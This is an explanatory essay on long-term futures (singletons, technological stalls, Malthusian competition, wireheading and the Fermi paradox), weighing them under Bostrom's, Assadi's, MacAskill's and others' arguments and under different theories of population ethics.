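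The tax would have to apply everywhere. If only one country adopted it, Bostrom argues, selection would "reemerge at a higher level", among countries instead of individuals. Suppose that country grows by 5 per cent a year, while a neighbour with no such tax and only efficient minds grows by 6 per cent. If they start out equally rich, the neighbour will be almost eleven times as rich after 250 years. A government that foresaw this might drop the tax long before it lost any territory.

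Bostrom allows that less efficient minds could survive without anyone setting out to create a singleton, if they joined the winning side in a war in return for permanent protection. But the victors could then enforce basic laws on everyone, which would make their alliance a kind of singleton. Bostrom considers the war a destructive and risky way to reach a peace that people could establish without it.

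A singleton that settled space would also have to stop its colonies from restarting the competition. Bostrom suggests building a desire to obey its basic laws into every colonist, and checking for that desire more strictly as technology improves. If each generation of colonies had a 1 per cent chance of producing a rebel, a rebellion would be almost certain within a thousand generations. If the chance started at 1 per cent and halved with every generation, the total chance of a rebellion would never exceed 2 per cent.

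### Assadi's three conditions

Assadi calls a future evolutionary if competition drives it in a direction that almost no one would have chosen. His main historical example is the spread of farming, in which early farmers displaced hunter-gatherers despite being more malnourished and diseased. Jared Diamond called farming "the worst mistake in the history of the human race", but Assadi replies that it wasn't really a mistake, since nobody chose it for humanity.

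Assadi thinks a world government, strong coordination between separate powers, or a strong defensive advantage might each prevent an evolutionary future. Bostrom defines a singleton so broadly that separate states would probably qualify if they coordinated closely enough to control all important competition, so he and Assadi disagree less than they appear to. States bound only by a treaty on one subject would not qualify, because they would still set their own taxes and could still fight over borders.

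The fishers of Alanya and the agreement on CFCs show that people can coordinate without a common ruler. To restrain military or economic competition in the same way, states would need better ways to check on one another. Assadi mentions zero-knowledge proofs, a cryptographic way to prove a statement true without revealing anything else. A country might one day use something similar to prove that its nuclear submarines could survive a surprise attack without giving away where they are. States could also deposit large sums that they would lose if they broke a treaty.

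But technology can help cheats as well as inspectors. In 2015 entrants in a programming contest had to write software for inspecting nuclear warheads that seemed to work properly but accepted fakes. The winning program changed how much of the data it analysed, so that an object with very little nuclear material passed as a warhead. A country using it could have got credit for dismantling fake bombs while keeping the real ones. Some writers expect advanced AIs to solve this problem by showing one another their code. Assadi isn't convinced, because the workings of a neural network may be as hard to read as those of a brain.

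Defensive advantage differs more clearly from a singleton. It is a state of technology in which holding territory is much easier than taking it, so people can ignore their rivals without being conquered. The Andaman Islanders, in the Indian Ocean, could remain hunter-gatherers for thousands of years because farmers had no ships that could reach them. Space might protect settlers in a similar way. In tens of billions of years, the expansion of the universe will have moved groups of galaxies so far apart that nothing can travel between them.

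Groups that value something other than growth could prepare for such a time by competing as hard as everyone else and postponing what they really wanted until they were safe. Their values would have to survive a very long wait, and an order of monks that spent ten thousand years as an army, for example, might no longer want a monastic life.

Defensive advantage weakens Bostrom's claim but doesn't refute it. A country with perfect borders could still fill up with its own most competitive citizens, so it would need a government strong enough to prevent this. In effect, many small singletons would replace one large one. They could protect what they already owned, but others might settle all the unclaimed stars, leaving them with a shrinking share of the total. The advantage might also disappear, as it did for European lords, whose castles protected them for centuries until cannon could breach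 the walls. A defensive advantage therefore seems most likely to last if technology has stopped improving.

### A lower bound on an evolutionary future

Assadi turns his three conditions into a formula:

P(evolutionary future) ≥ P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination, if there is no world government) × P(no strong defensive advantage, if there is neither)

Assadi doesn't assign values to the three probabilities. If they were 0.6, 0.7 and 0.6, for example, their product would be 0.252, so an evolutionary future would have at least a 25 per cent chance. Three equal probabilities would have to be about 0.37 each to lower that bound to 5 per cent. Being 95 per cent sure that any one of the conditions fails would also lower it to 5 per cent or less. Assadi argues that a person needs quite confident beliefs about the far future to dismiss the possibility of an evolutionary one.

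The second and third probabilities apply only to worlds in which the earlier conditions have failed. This matters because the same technologies could help both a world government and a treaty. If no world government ever formed because people couldn't detect cheating, treaties probably wouldn't work well either. Someone who gives strong coordination a 40 per cent chance overall might have to give it only 20 per cent if there is no world government, which would raise the second factor from 0.6 to 0.8.

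The result is a lower bound because a condition could hold without preventing an evolutionary future. In the example, a world government forms 40 per cent of the time. If half of those governments broke up or never restrained competition, and competition then determined the outcome, the probability of an evolutionary future would rise from 25 to about 45 per cent. A world government that lasted a million years would cover only a thousandth of the next billion years. The calculation also leaves out extinction, and a 20 per cent chance of humanity dying out first would lower the original 25 per cent to about 20.

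The bound requires that competition always wins when all three conditions are absent. Finnveden and colleagues describe a world in which it might not, where technology is complete, people don't die of old age, and anyone can cheaply build AI that faithfully pursues their goals and is equally good at acquiring resources whatever those goals are. A monastery and an arms company could then use equally capable machines, so neither would gain an advantage from its ultimate goals.

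Both would also have to save at the same rate. Suppose they started out equally rich, and the company reinvested everything and grew by 5 per cent a year, while the monastery spent a little on candles and grew by 4.5 per cent. After a thousand years, the company would be almost 120 times as rich. The monastery could keep up only by postponing its spending. Even if competition determined the outcome, people might like it, for example if friendly, contented workers turned out to be the most productive. By Assadi's definition, that might not be an evolutionary future. If competition led to an unwanted future in only half the cases where all three conditions were absent, those cases would contribute about 13 per cent instead of 25.

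### The six pairs

These arguments help show which of the four scenarios can occur together.

| Pair | Can they coexist? | Does one tend to lead to the other? | What would prevent the combination? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singleton and stalled technology | Yes | A singleton could halt research, and a stall could help it stay in power | Rulers who want new technology, or a stall too early for anyone to control the world |
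| Singleton and Malthusian condition | Only if the singleton lets population grow | If a singleton broke up, unlimited growth could resume | Worldwide limits on births and copying |
| Singleton and wireheading | Yes | A singleton could protect wireheading or impose it | A ban, or rulers who need an active population |
| Stalled technology and Malthusian condition | Yes | A stall makes a return to subsistence more likely | Lasting limits on population |
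| Stalled technology and wireheading | Yes, if the devices exist before the stall | Wireheading could cause a stall | A stall before anyone invents the devices, or machines that continue the research |
| Malthusian condition and wireheading | Usually not for long | Malthusian competition tends to end wireheading | Competition for the resources that wireheads use |

A singleton that halts technology is perhaps the most natural combination. Assadi quotes Caplan's warning that a totalitarian world government could "economically and scientifically stagnate without falling behind", because it would have no rivals. Caplan adds that stagnation might make it more stable, since officials would find "avoid all change" easier to follow than a rule against only dangerous changes. However, Assadi cites Hanson's suspicion that a world government would decay without competition, much as old firms and software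 do. A government that had banned research might be unable to invent a remedy for this decay.

A stall can also prevent a singleton. If technology had stopped improving in 1400, no ruler could have controlled a planet whose continents were mostly out of contact with one another. A stall today might leave governments without the loyal AI that could protect their rule for millions of years. A permanent stall and a lasting singleton could coexist only if technology advanced far enough to make the singleton stable before progress stopped.

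A singleton comes closest to excluding the Malthusian condition, because it could limit births and copying everywhere, but it might choose not to. Its founders might believe that a larger population is always better, or that limiting families is a sin. Rulers who owned the land would also gain from population growth, because rents rise as wages fall. If the singleton allowed this growth to continue, the world would have a single government and most of its citizens would live at subsistence. A singleton that had kept incomes high could also break up, and its former provinces might then race to increase their populations.

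A singleton could make wireheading much more durable than separate countries could, because it could stop abstainers from multiplying. With eight billion ageless wireheads and 80 million abstainers, it could keep 99 per cent of the population wireheaded by holding the number of abstainers constant. If the rulers wireheaded too, AI would have to enforce the limit.

Rulers might also impose wireheading, since contented subjects are unlikely to rebel. Aldous Huxley's novel *Brave New World* (1932) comes close to combining three of the scenarios. Its world government restricts science and keeps citizens content with a drug called soma. It also decides how many people to produce, so the population never grows to the point where people can barely subsist.

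Stalled technology makes a Malthusian future more likely because inventions stop raising incomes and selection has time to spread the customs that make populations grow faster. If 1 per cent of the population follows a custom that makes their numbers grow 0.1 per cent a year faster than everyone else's, they need about 4,600 years to become the majority. If a new technology changes which customs are advantageous every fifty years, their numbers rise only about 5 per cent relative to everyone else's before the advantage disappears. Once technology has stalled, they can keep gaining until they have replaced nearly everyone else.

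A stall caused by depopulation would have the opposite effect at first. Land and buildings would be plentiful while the population shrank, and incomes might stay well above subsistence. If the groups with large families later filled the world again, they would supply new researchers, and technology might start improving again before incomes had fallen far. The stall and the Malthusian condition could last together only if even a large population found too few new ideas to keep ahead of its own growth.

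Wireheading could bring technology to a halt, since people who feel perfectly satisfied have little reason to do research. Machines might continue the research, but only if someone had given them that goal. A stall could also make wireheading less common, because the devices would stop improving while resistance kept growing among the descendants of people who refused them.

Malthusian pressure is hardest on wireheads who have no property. In a world at subsistence, a worker would usually outbid an idle upload for the computer the upload runs on. But wireheads with enough savings could live on their investments.

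Malthusian competition and wireheading could last together if employers used pleasure to reward work. In 2002 researchers at the State University of New York steered rats along chosen routes by rewarding correct turns with pulses of current to the brain. An employer could reward uploads with a similar pulse for each finished task. The pulse would cost almost nothing, so employers who used it might outcompete those who had to offer holidays. Most minds could then live at subsistence while getting nearly all their satisfaction from direct stimulation. But competition would only ensure that the pulse made them work, and they might want it desperately without enjoying it, as some rats in earlier experiments may have done.

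### What the silence of the sky can tell us

Nobody has watched a civilisation settle into any of these states, but older civilisations elsewhere may have done so. In 1950 the physicist Enrico Fermi asked where they all were. Our galaxy has more than 100 billion stars, and by many estimates settlers could cross it in about ten million years, a small fraction of its age. Yet astronomers have found no sign of other civilisations. *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* (2024) describes what Hanson calls the Great Filter, which is whatever prevents dead matter from turning into a civilisation that spreads across a galaxy. The filter is behind us if life hardly ever begins, but it may still be ahead if civilisations nearly always stop before they spread.

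In *Runaway consumerism explains the Fermi Paradox* (2006), the evolutionary psychologist Geoffrey Miller suggested that aliens "just get addicted to computer games" rather than blow themselves up. Evolved minds pursue things that used to go with reproduction, such as sweet food, attractive mates and the respect of friends, not reproduction itself. Technology can usually supply a convincing imitation more easily than the real thing, and it improves faster than resistance to it evolves. Colonising a galaxy is far harder than pretending to have done so. Miller thinks most intelligent species gradually devote more to their pleasures and less to their children until they die out. He includes drugs as well as games, so his explanation covers both wireheading and milder substitutes for it.

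People vary in how well they resist temptation, and Miller himself expects those who prefer hard work and large families to "inherit the earth". The same could happen on other planets, so his account seems to predict that civilisations would settle space after a delay. It could explain a completely silent galaxy only if almost every civilisation died out before its resisters took over, or if the resisters all stayed at home.

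Sandberg, Drexler and Ord (2018) make a similar point about every explanation of this kind in *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox*. A mechanism that stops 99 per cent of civilisations from expanding would do little to explain why we see no sign of any. If 10,000 civilisations had arisen in the galaxy and each independently had a 1 per cent chance of expanding, the chance that none did would be about 2 in 10^44.

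They also doubt that the silence needs such an explanation. Estimates of the number of civilisations usually multiply several factors, such as the fraction of suitable planets on which life begins, using a single best guess for each. In one simplified example, they use nine factors, each somewhere between 0 and 0.2. Taking 0.1 for each gives one civilisation per billion stars, or about 100 in a galaxy of 100 billion stars. An empty galaxy would then be almost impossible. But when they draw each factor at random from its range, the galaxy is empty 21 per cent of the time, because a few low factors can make the product tiny.

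When they use realistic, far wider ranges and take the silence into account, they get a 53 to 99.6 per cent chance that we are alone in the galaxy, depending on which observations they include. The silence lowers their middle estimate of how often life begins by a factor of between 7 and 10^37, but their middle estimate of how long civilisations last by at most about half. The silence is therefore mainly evidence that life is rare, and very weak evidence about our own future. This could change if biologists learned much more about the origin of life. For example, if they found that life had begun independently on Mars, explanations like Miller's would become more plausible.

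In *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare*, Hanson, Martin and colleagues (2021) distinguish quiet civilisations from "loud" ones, which expand fast, last a long time and visibly change the space they occupy. Even if very few civilisations became loud, those few would have most of the effect on the universe. In their model, loud civilisations already control 40 to 50 per cent of the universe. We don't see them because they expand at more than half the speed of light. They would already have reached most places from which we could see them, and we would not have evolved there.

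Miller's explanation requires many quiet civilisations. In this model, the chance that a quiet civilisation becomes loud must be below about 1 in 10,000 for us to expect that even one other quiet civilisation has ever existed in our galaxy. It must be below about 1 in 10 million for us to expect that one is active now, assuming that quiet civilisations last a million years. So if wireheading keeps them quiet, it must almost never fail. These figures don't apply if interstellar settlement is impossible, because the model assumes that some civilisations expand.

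The lack of radio signals needs even less explanation than the lack of settlers. Spahn and Teufl (2026), in *Revisiting the Fermi Paradox*, calculate the chance that Earth would have received a signal in the roughly 65 years that people have been able to listen for one. The median is below 42 per cent across a wide range of assumptions, and below 6 per cent if life elsewhere also needs about 4.5 billion years to reach our stage. Their model doesn't include settlement, though, so it can't explain why nobody has come here.

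Other writers have used the same silence to support different scenarios. Corbet (2025), in *A Less Terrifying Universe?*, proposes that technology everywhere levels off not far above ours, and that civilisations lose interest in exploring after meeting a few others much like themselves. He admits that this may require every civilisation in the galaxy to decide against self-replicating probes. *The Sustainability Solution to the Fermi Paradox* (2009) suggests that exponential growth may be impossible to sustain. According to *That is not dead which can eternal lie* (2017), early civilisations may be lying dormant until the universe gets colder and computing takes less energy. They would first need to solve their coordination problems, and the paper presents singletons as a plausible way to do so.

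*Population Growth, Energy Use, and the Implications for the Search* (2018) points out that nobody can demonstrate a sociological explanation of the silence without evidence about alien minds or societies. We can't tell from the silence alone which explanation is right, because they all predict it. Suppose that, before looking at the sky, someone thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that life is rare, a 10 per cent chance that wireheading stops every civilisation, a 10 per cent chance that technology always stalls too early for settlement, and a 20 per cent chance that the galaxy is full of visible settlers. An empty sky rules out the last possibility. The others rise in proportion, to 75, 12.5 and 12.5 per cent, so wireheading remains as likely as a stall.

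## How good or bad each scenario would be

How good a scenario would be is a separate question from how likely it is. Someone who thinks that stalled technology and a society of wireheads are equally likely may still hope for one and dread the other. Nor does whatever wins a competition necessarily deserve to win. Bostrom points out that if a plague killed every mammal, it would have proved fitter than they were, but its victory wouldn't be a good thing.

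Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025), in *No Easy Eutopia*, describe three main theories of what makes a life go well. Hedonism counts only conscious experience, so a life is good if its pleasures outweigh its suffering. Preference-satisfactionism counts how far people get what they want. The objective list view also counts goods such as knowledge, friendship and the appreciation of beauty. These theories mostly agree about how to help people today, since health and money are useful on all of them. They would disagree much more about a civilisation that could design its own minds, because it could create minds that are blissful but have no friends.

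Philosophers also disagree about how to compare populations of different sizes. The total view adds up everyone's wellbeing, and the average view divides that sum by the number of people. In the table, a wellbeing of 0 means a life that is neither good nor bad for the person living it, and 100 means a superb one. The table compares 10 billion people at 80 with 10 trillion people at 1.

| View | Small rich world | Huge poor world | Which is better? |
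|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 80 | 1 | Rich |
| Total | 800 billion | 10 trillion | Poor |
| Critical-level | 780 billion | −10 trillion | Rich |
| Variable-value | 727 billion | 99 billion | Rich |

A critical-level view subtracts a positive critical level, here 2, from each person's wellbeing, so a life at 1 counts as −1. A variable-value view combines the total and average views. The version in the table multiplies average wellbeing by N/(1 + N/K), where N is the population and K is 100 billion, so each extra person adds less value as the population grows.

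### A vast number of poor lives

The philosopher Derek Parfit called the total view's preference for the poor world the repugnant conclusion. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984) he showed how hard it is to avoid. Suppose we add another 10 billion people at 20 to the 10 billion at 80, without affecting anyone else. This hardly seems worse, since the newcomers have lives worth living. If we then redistribute so that all 20 billion are at 55, the outcome is more equal and the total is higher. Repeating these two steps gives ever larger populations with ever worse lives.

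The other views have strange implications too. On the average view, if everyone were in agony, adding people in slightly milder agony would improve the world. On the critical-level view in the table, adding one person at −100 is better than adding 200 people at 1. In 2021 a group of 29 philosophers and economists argued that a theory can imply the repugnant conclusion and still be acceptable.

Hanson's Malthusian forecast may be less bleak than Parfit's poor world, because Hanson expects people at subsistence to be basically happy. If their welfare were 40 instead of 1, only 20 billion of them would be needed to match the rich world on the total view, and preferring the more populous world would seem much less repugnant. But life at subsistence might not be worth living. If the 10 trillion people had a welfare of −1, their numbers would make the world far worse on the total view.

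Even a supporter of the total view may want to stop population growth before incomes fall to subsistence. Suppose a civilisation divides a fixed total income, Y, equally, so that each person gets y, and each person's wellbeing is ln(y/b), where b is the income at which life is just worth living. Total wellbeing is then (Y/y) · ln(y/b), which is highest when y is about 2.7 times b. If competition pushed incomes down from that level to 1.1 times b, there would be about two and a half times as many people, but less than a quarter as much total wellbeing.

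How good each scenario would be also depends on how much weight suffering gets. MacAskill (2025), in *Better Futures*, tentatively counts suffering 4 to 10 times as heavily as happiness. At a weight of 10, a poor world would have no net value if one person in eleven suffered as much as each of the others enjoyed life. At a weight of 4, the share would be one in five.

If competition eliminated consciousness, as in Bostrom's first dystopia, a hedonist would see no value in the resulting world, however rich it was. Bostrom compares its inhabitants to corporations and states, which we usually value only for what they do for people. Someone who values satisfied preferences could disagree, but only if a being that feels nothing can have preferences that matter. Bostrom also thinks it would be a disaster if conscious, playful minds survived as a shrinking minority, because the rest would use up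 resources that could have supported more of them. On the average view, having fewer such minds would not in itself be a loss.

### What a wirehead lacks

Hedonists have the most reason to welcome wireheading, if the device produces pleasure and not just craving. Moorhouse and MacAskill describe a future full of "happiness machines", blissful beings without meaningful autonomy or growth. On an objective list view, such a future might lose almost everything of value. But if only experience matters, a world of friendship, art and discovery might waste resources that could have supported far more bliss.

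Suppose the energy for one ordinary life could support ten wireheads. The ordinary life scores 50 for pleasure and 50 for other goods, such as friendship and knowledge, while each wirehead scores 100 for pleasure and 0 for the rest. A hedonist prefers the wireheads by 1,000 to 50. Someone who adds the two scores together still prefers them, by 1,000 to 100. The ordinary life wins if we multiply each individual's two scores, because every wirehead then gets zero. Someone who rejects wireheading in a case like this therefore has to hold that pleasure is worth much less without the other goods, not just that those goods matter too.

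If a good life consists of satisfied preferences, how good wireheading would be depends on which preferences count. A woman who dreamed of becoming a surgeon might get an implant that removes this ambition and leaves her wanting only the electrical stimulation it provides. The implant would satisfy all her present preferences, but she would never become a surgeon. If only present preferences count, parents could guarantee their children perfect lives by designing them to want very little.

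### What a stall would cost

On the total view, an early stall could be an enormous loss even if everyone was happy, because civilisation might never leave the Solar System. By Moorhouse and MacAskill's figures, we could in principle affect 20 billion galaxies, so even a civilisation that filled the Milky Way would use only a tiny fraction of what was available. A stall at technological maturity would lose much less, since people would already be able to settle space.

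But a stall might also prevent dangerous inventions. Suppose a stalled world is certain to be worth 1, while further progress has a 90 per cent chance of causing extinction, worth 0, and a 10 per cent chance of leading to a future worth V. Progress has the higher expected value if V is more than 10. On the total view, V could be in the billions, so progress would be worth even a 90 per cent risk of extinction. Someone who thinks a larger population adds little might put V at 2, and would choose the stall.

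An early stall might be good if suffering matters most. Center on Long-Term Risk's *How Would Catastrophic Risks Affect Prospects for Compromise?* argues that most civilisations that colonised space, whether controlled by humans or AI, would spread suffering into the galaxy. A stall that kept civilisation on one planet would limit that suffering.

The timing of a stall could also matter. *Enlightenment values in a vulnerable world*, a critique of Bostrom's case for global surveillance, describes him as assuming that mature technology would be safe and that only the path to it is dangerous. If that assumption is right, a stall halfway could leave people with engineered viruses but without the technology to stop them.

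### Good futures that fall far short

Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that a future could seem wonderful to everyone in it and still have only a small fraction of the value it could have had. They measure a future's value by comparing it with a gamble between the best feasible future and extinction. If a guaranteed future is exactly as good as a 10 per cent chance of the best and a 90 per cent chance of extinction, it is worth 10 per cent of the best. A "mostly-great" future is worth at least half as much as the best.

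Their example is a "common-sense utopia" of a hundred billion happy people free to live as they like, with peace, restored nature and very little suffering. It could still have a serious flaw that nobody living there minded. It might be far too small, for instance, or its people might own digital minds that enjoyed their work but deserved to be free.

If a future's value is the product of several factors, a low score on just one of them can remove most of the value. Suppose there are five independent factors, each equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The average future scores about 0.03, while the best one in a thousand score at least 0.48. If we treat 0.48 as the best feasible score, only about 1.5 per cent of futures reach half of it. These numbers are only an illustration, since nobody knows how many factors there are, and the model leaves out futures with negative value.

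They then ask which moral views would make a mostly-great future easy to reach, and find few. If value keeps rising in proportion to the resources used, people would have to use most of the accessible galaxies in nearly the best way. If the value of good things has an upper limit, a modest civilisation might get close to it. But if bad things count separately and their badness has a similar limit, one solar system's worth of bad lives could cancel most of the value of a civilisation spread across billions of galaxies.

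MacAskill estimates in Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) that if humanity survives, the future will on average be worth 5 to 10 per cent of the best feasible one. If humanity has an 80 per cent chance of surviving and the future would then be worth 10 per cent, the expected value is 8 per cent. Making survival certain would raise this to 10 per cent, whereas making the future perfect if humanity survives would raise it to 80 per cent, a gain 36 times as large.

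A common objection is that this undervalues very good futures. If value rises in proportion to resources, a 1 in 100,000 chance of a near-best future, with extinction almost certain otherwise, could be better than a guaranteed common-sense utopia. Moorhouse and MacAskill admit that this can seem fanatical. *Radical longtermism and the seduction of endless growth* questions the underlying idea that we should respond to value by maximising it. Someone can love her garden without wanting a trillion gardens. MacAskill replies to such worries that people can care how good the future is without believing they must always maximise the good.

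A reader in the *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse* asked why anyone should aim at a target they will probably miss instead of steadily improving society. Moorhouse agreed that the plan most likely to produce a great future might be a bad plan, such as giving one person all the power and hoping they decide wisely. He hoped that the two approaches would lead to similar actions in practice. The reader pointed out that they may not, because the nearest improvement sometimes leads away from the best outcome.

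### The benefits and dangers of a singleton

Bostrom says a singleton could be good, bad or neutral. A good one could prevent wars and races to colonise space, and save most of what countries spend on arms, about 2.5 per cent of world output. If people created it before anyone gained a decisive technological lead, they might share the benefits more evenly than the winner of a race would.

The greatest danger of a singleton is that one bad government would ruin a whole civilisation. Today, people can flee a badly run country, foreign governments can intervene, and a richer neighbour can be a model for reform. About three million people left East Germany before the Berlin Wall went up, and those who stayed could see from West Germany that they could live differently. The subjects of a bad singleton would have nowhere to go. Bostrom suggests that a good singleton could reduce this danger by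 keeping a variety of societies within it.

Suppose that any government has a 1 in 500 chance each year of becoming a tyranny, and that a tyranny with foreign rivals has a 1 in 50 chance each year of ending. In the long run, countries would then spend about 9 per cent of the time under tyranny. If a singleton were just as likely to become a tyranny, but its tyranny had only a 1 in 100,000 chance of ending each year, the world would spend 99.5 per cent of the time under tyranny. The singleton's yearly chance of becoming a tyranny would have to be about 1 in a million to bring that back to 9 per cent.

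Caplan writes that the best thing about the main totalitarian regimes is that they did not last very long (essay on the totalitarian threat, excerpted on Econlib, 2005). The Soviet government killed far fewer of its own people after Stalin died, and Deng Xiaoping let the Chinese return to relatively normal lives after Mao's death. Caplan guesses that there is a 5 per cent chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge in the next thousand years and last for at least another thousand (quoted on Econlib, 2008). He also warns that people who want a world government to prevent other catastrophes could bring about this greater one. However, 80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism* points out that such a regime would first have to dominate much of the world, and then eliminate external competition, internal resistance and social change.

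### One ruler or many people

If only a narrow range of futures would be great, even a kind dictator would probably fail to bring one about. *Convergence and Compromise* considers whether a dictator with superintelligent advisers might work out what is valuable and pursue it. If there are objective moral truths, they may seem so alien that the dictator doesn't want to act on them. If there are none, nothing ensures that the dictator's conclusions will match anyone else's.

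If many people held power, a few who cared about the right things could trade with the rest. For example, people who mainly want to live well near Earth could leave distant galaxies to those who want to fill them with happy lives. If one person in a thousand would end up with the right values, a ruler chosen at random would have a 0.1 per cent chance of being such a person, while a random group of a thousand would have a 63 per cent chance of including at least one. Forethought's *The value of moral diversity* estimates that the gains from adding more people continue up to about a million. A lone ruler might also lack honest critics because, as the paper points out, the people around him would depend on him completely.

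However, people who can trade can also make threats. Someone might threaten to create suffering minds unless others gave up some of their resources. A singleton could prevent this, but so could a legal system that all the parties obeyed.

*Moral public goods are a big deal* (Forethought, 2026), by Davidson, MacAskill and Taylor, makes a different case for sharing power. A moral public good is something that many people want for moral reasons, such as an end to poverty in distant countries. In the paper's example, a million people own a galaxy each, which they can fill with simulations of themselves or with happy civilisations that everybody values. Each owner values one galaxy of his own simulations as much as a thousand galaxies of happy civilisations, and doesn't care about other people's simulations.

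If everyone acts alone, they all simulate themselves, and each gets the equivalent of 1,000 happy galaxies. If they all agree to create happy civilisations instead, each gets a million. In this example, the deal is worthwhile only if there are more people than the number of happy galaxies each would trade for one filled with simulations of himself. A dictator who owned all the galaxies would have nobody to make this deal with and would fill them with himself.

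But each owner would do slightly better by cheating. If the other 999,999 kept the agreement, simulating himself would get him the equivalent of 1,000,999 happy galaxies. A contract that needed everyone's signature would fail if one person refused, and if it needed only 90 per cent, many would hope that others would sign instead. The three therefore favour a government that answers to many people and can tax them. In Bostrom's terms, this government could be a singleton, so their argument is a reason to oppose a single ruler but not necessarily a single world government.

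They also discuss cases in which their argument fails. If people spend a fixed share of their income on moral causes however much good it does, as many seem to today, the agreement would change nothing. A dictator could also be easier to satisfy than a million people. If there were a million galaxies and everybody wanted one for themselves before caring about anything else, a dictator would have 999,999 left for good causes, while a million owners would have none. Even a selfish dictator might fund common goods if he treated his own choice as evidence of what similar minds elsewhere in the universe would choose, but this depends on a disputed theory of rational choice.

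The shared goal could also be bad, such as punishing wrongdoers excessively, or it could be narrow. If a nationalist values benefits to her country 100 times as much as benefits to the world, she would do better to make a deal with a billion compatriots than with all 10 billion people. A commenter on the post *Moral public goods* suspected that people give to the poor mainly to see themselves as good, rather than because they want poverty to end. If so, they might not vote for a tax that ended poverty but gave them no personal credit. A government that could tax every galaxy would also be a great prize for a would-be dictator, who could spend all the revenue on copies of himself.
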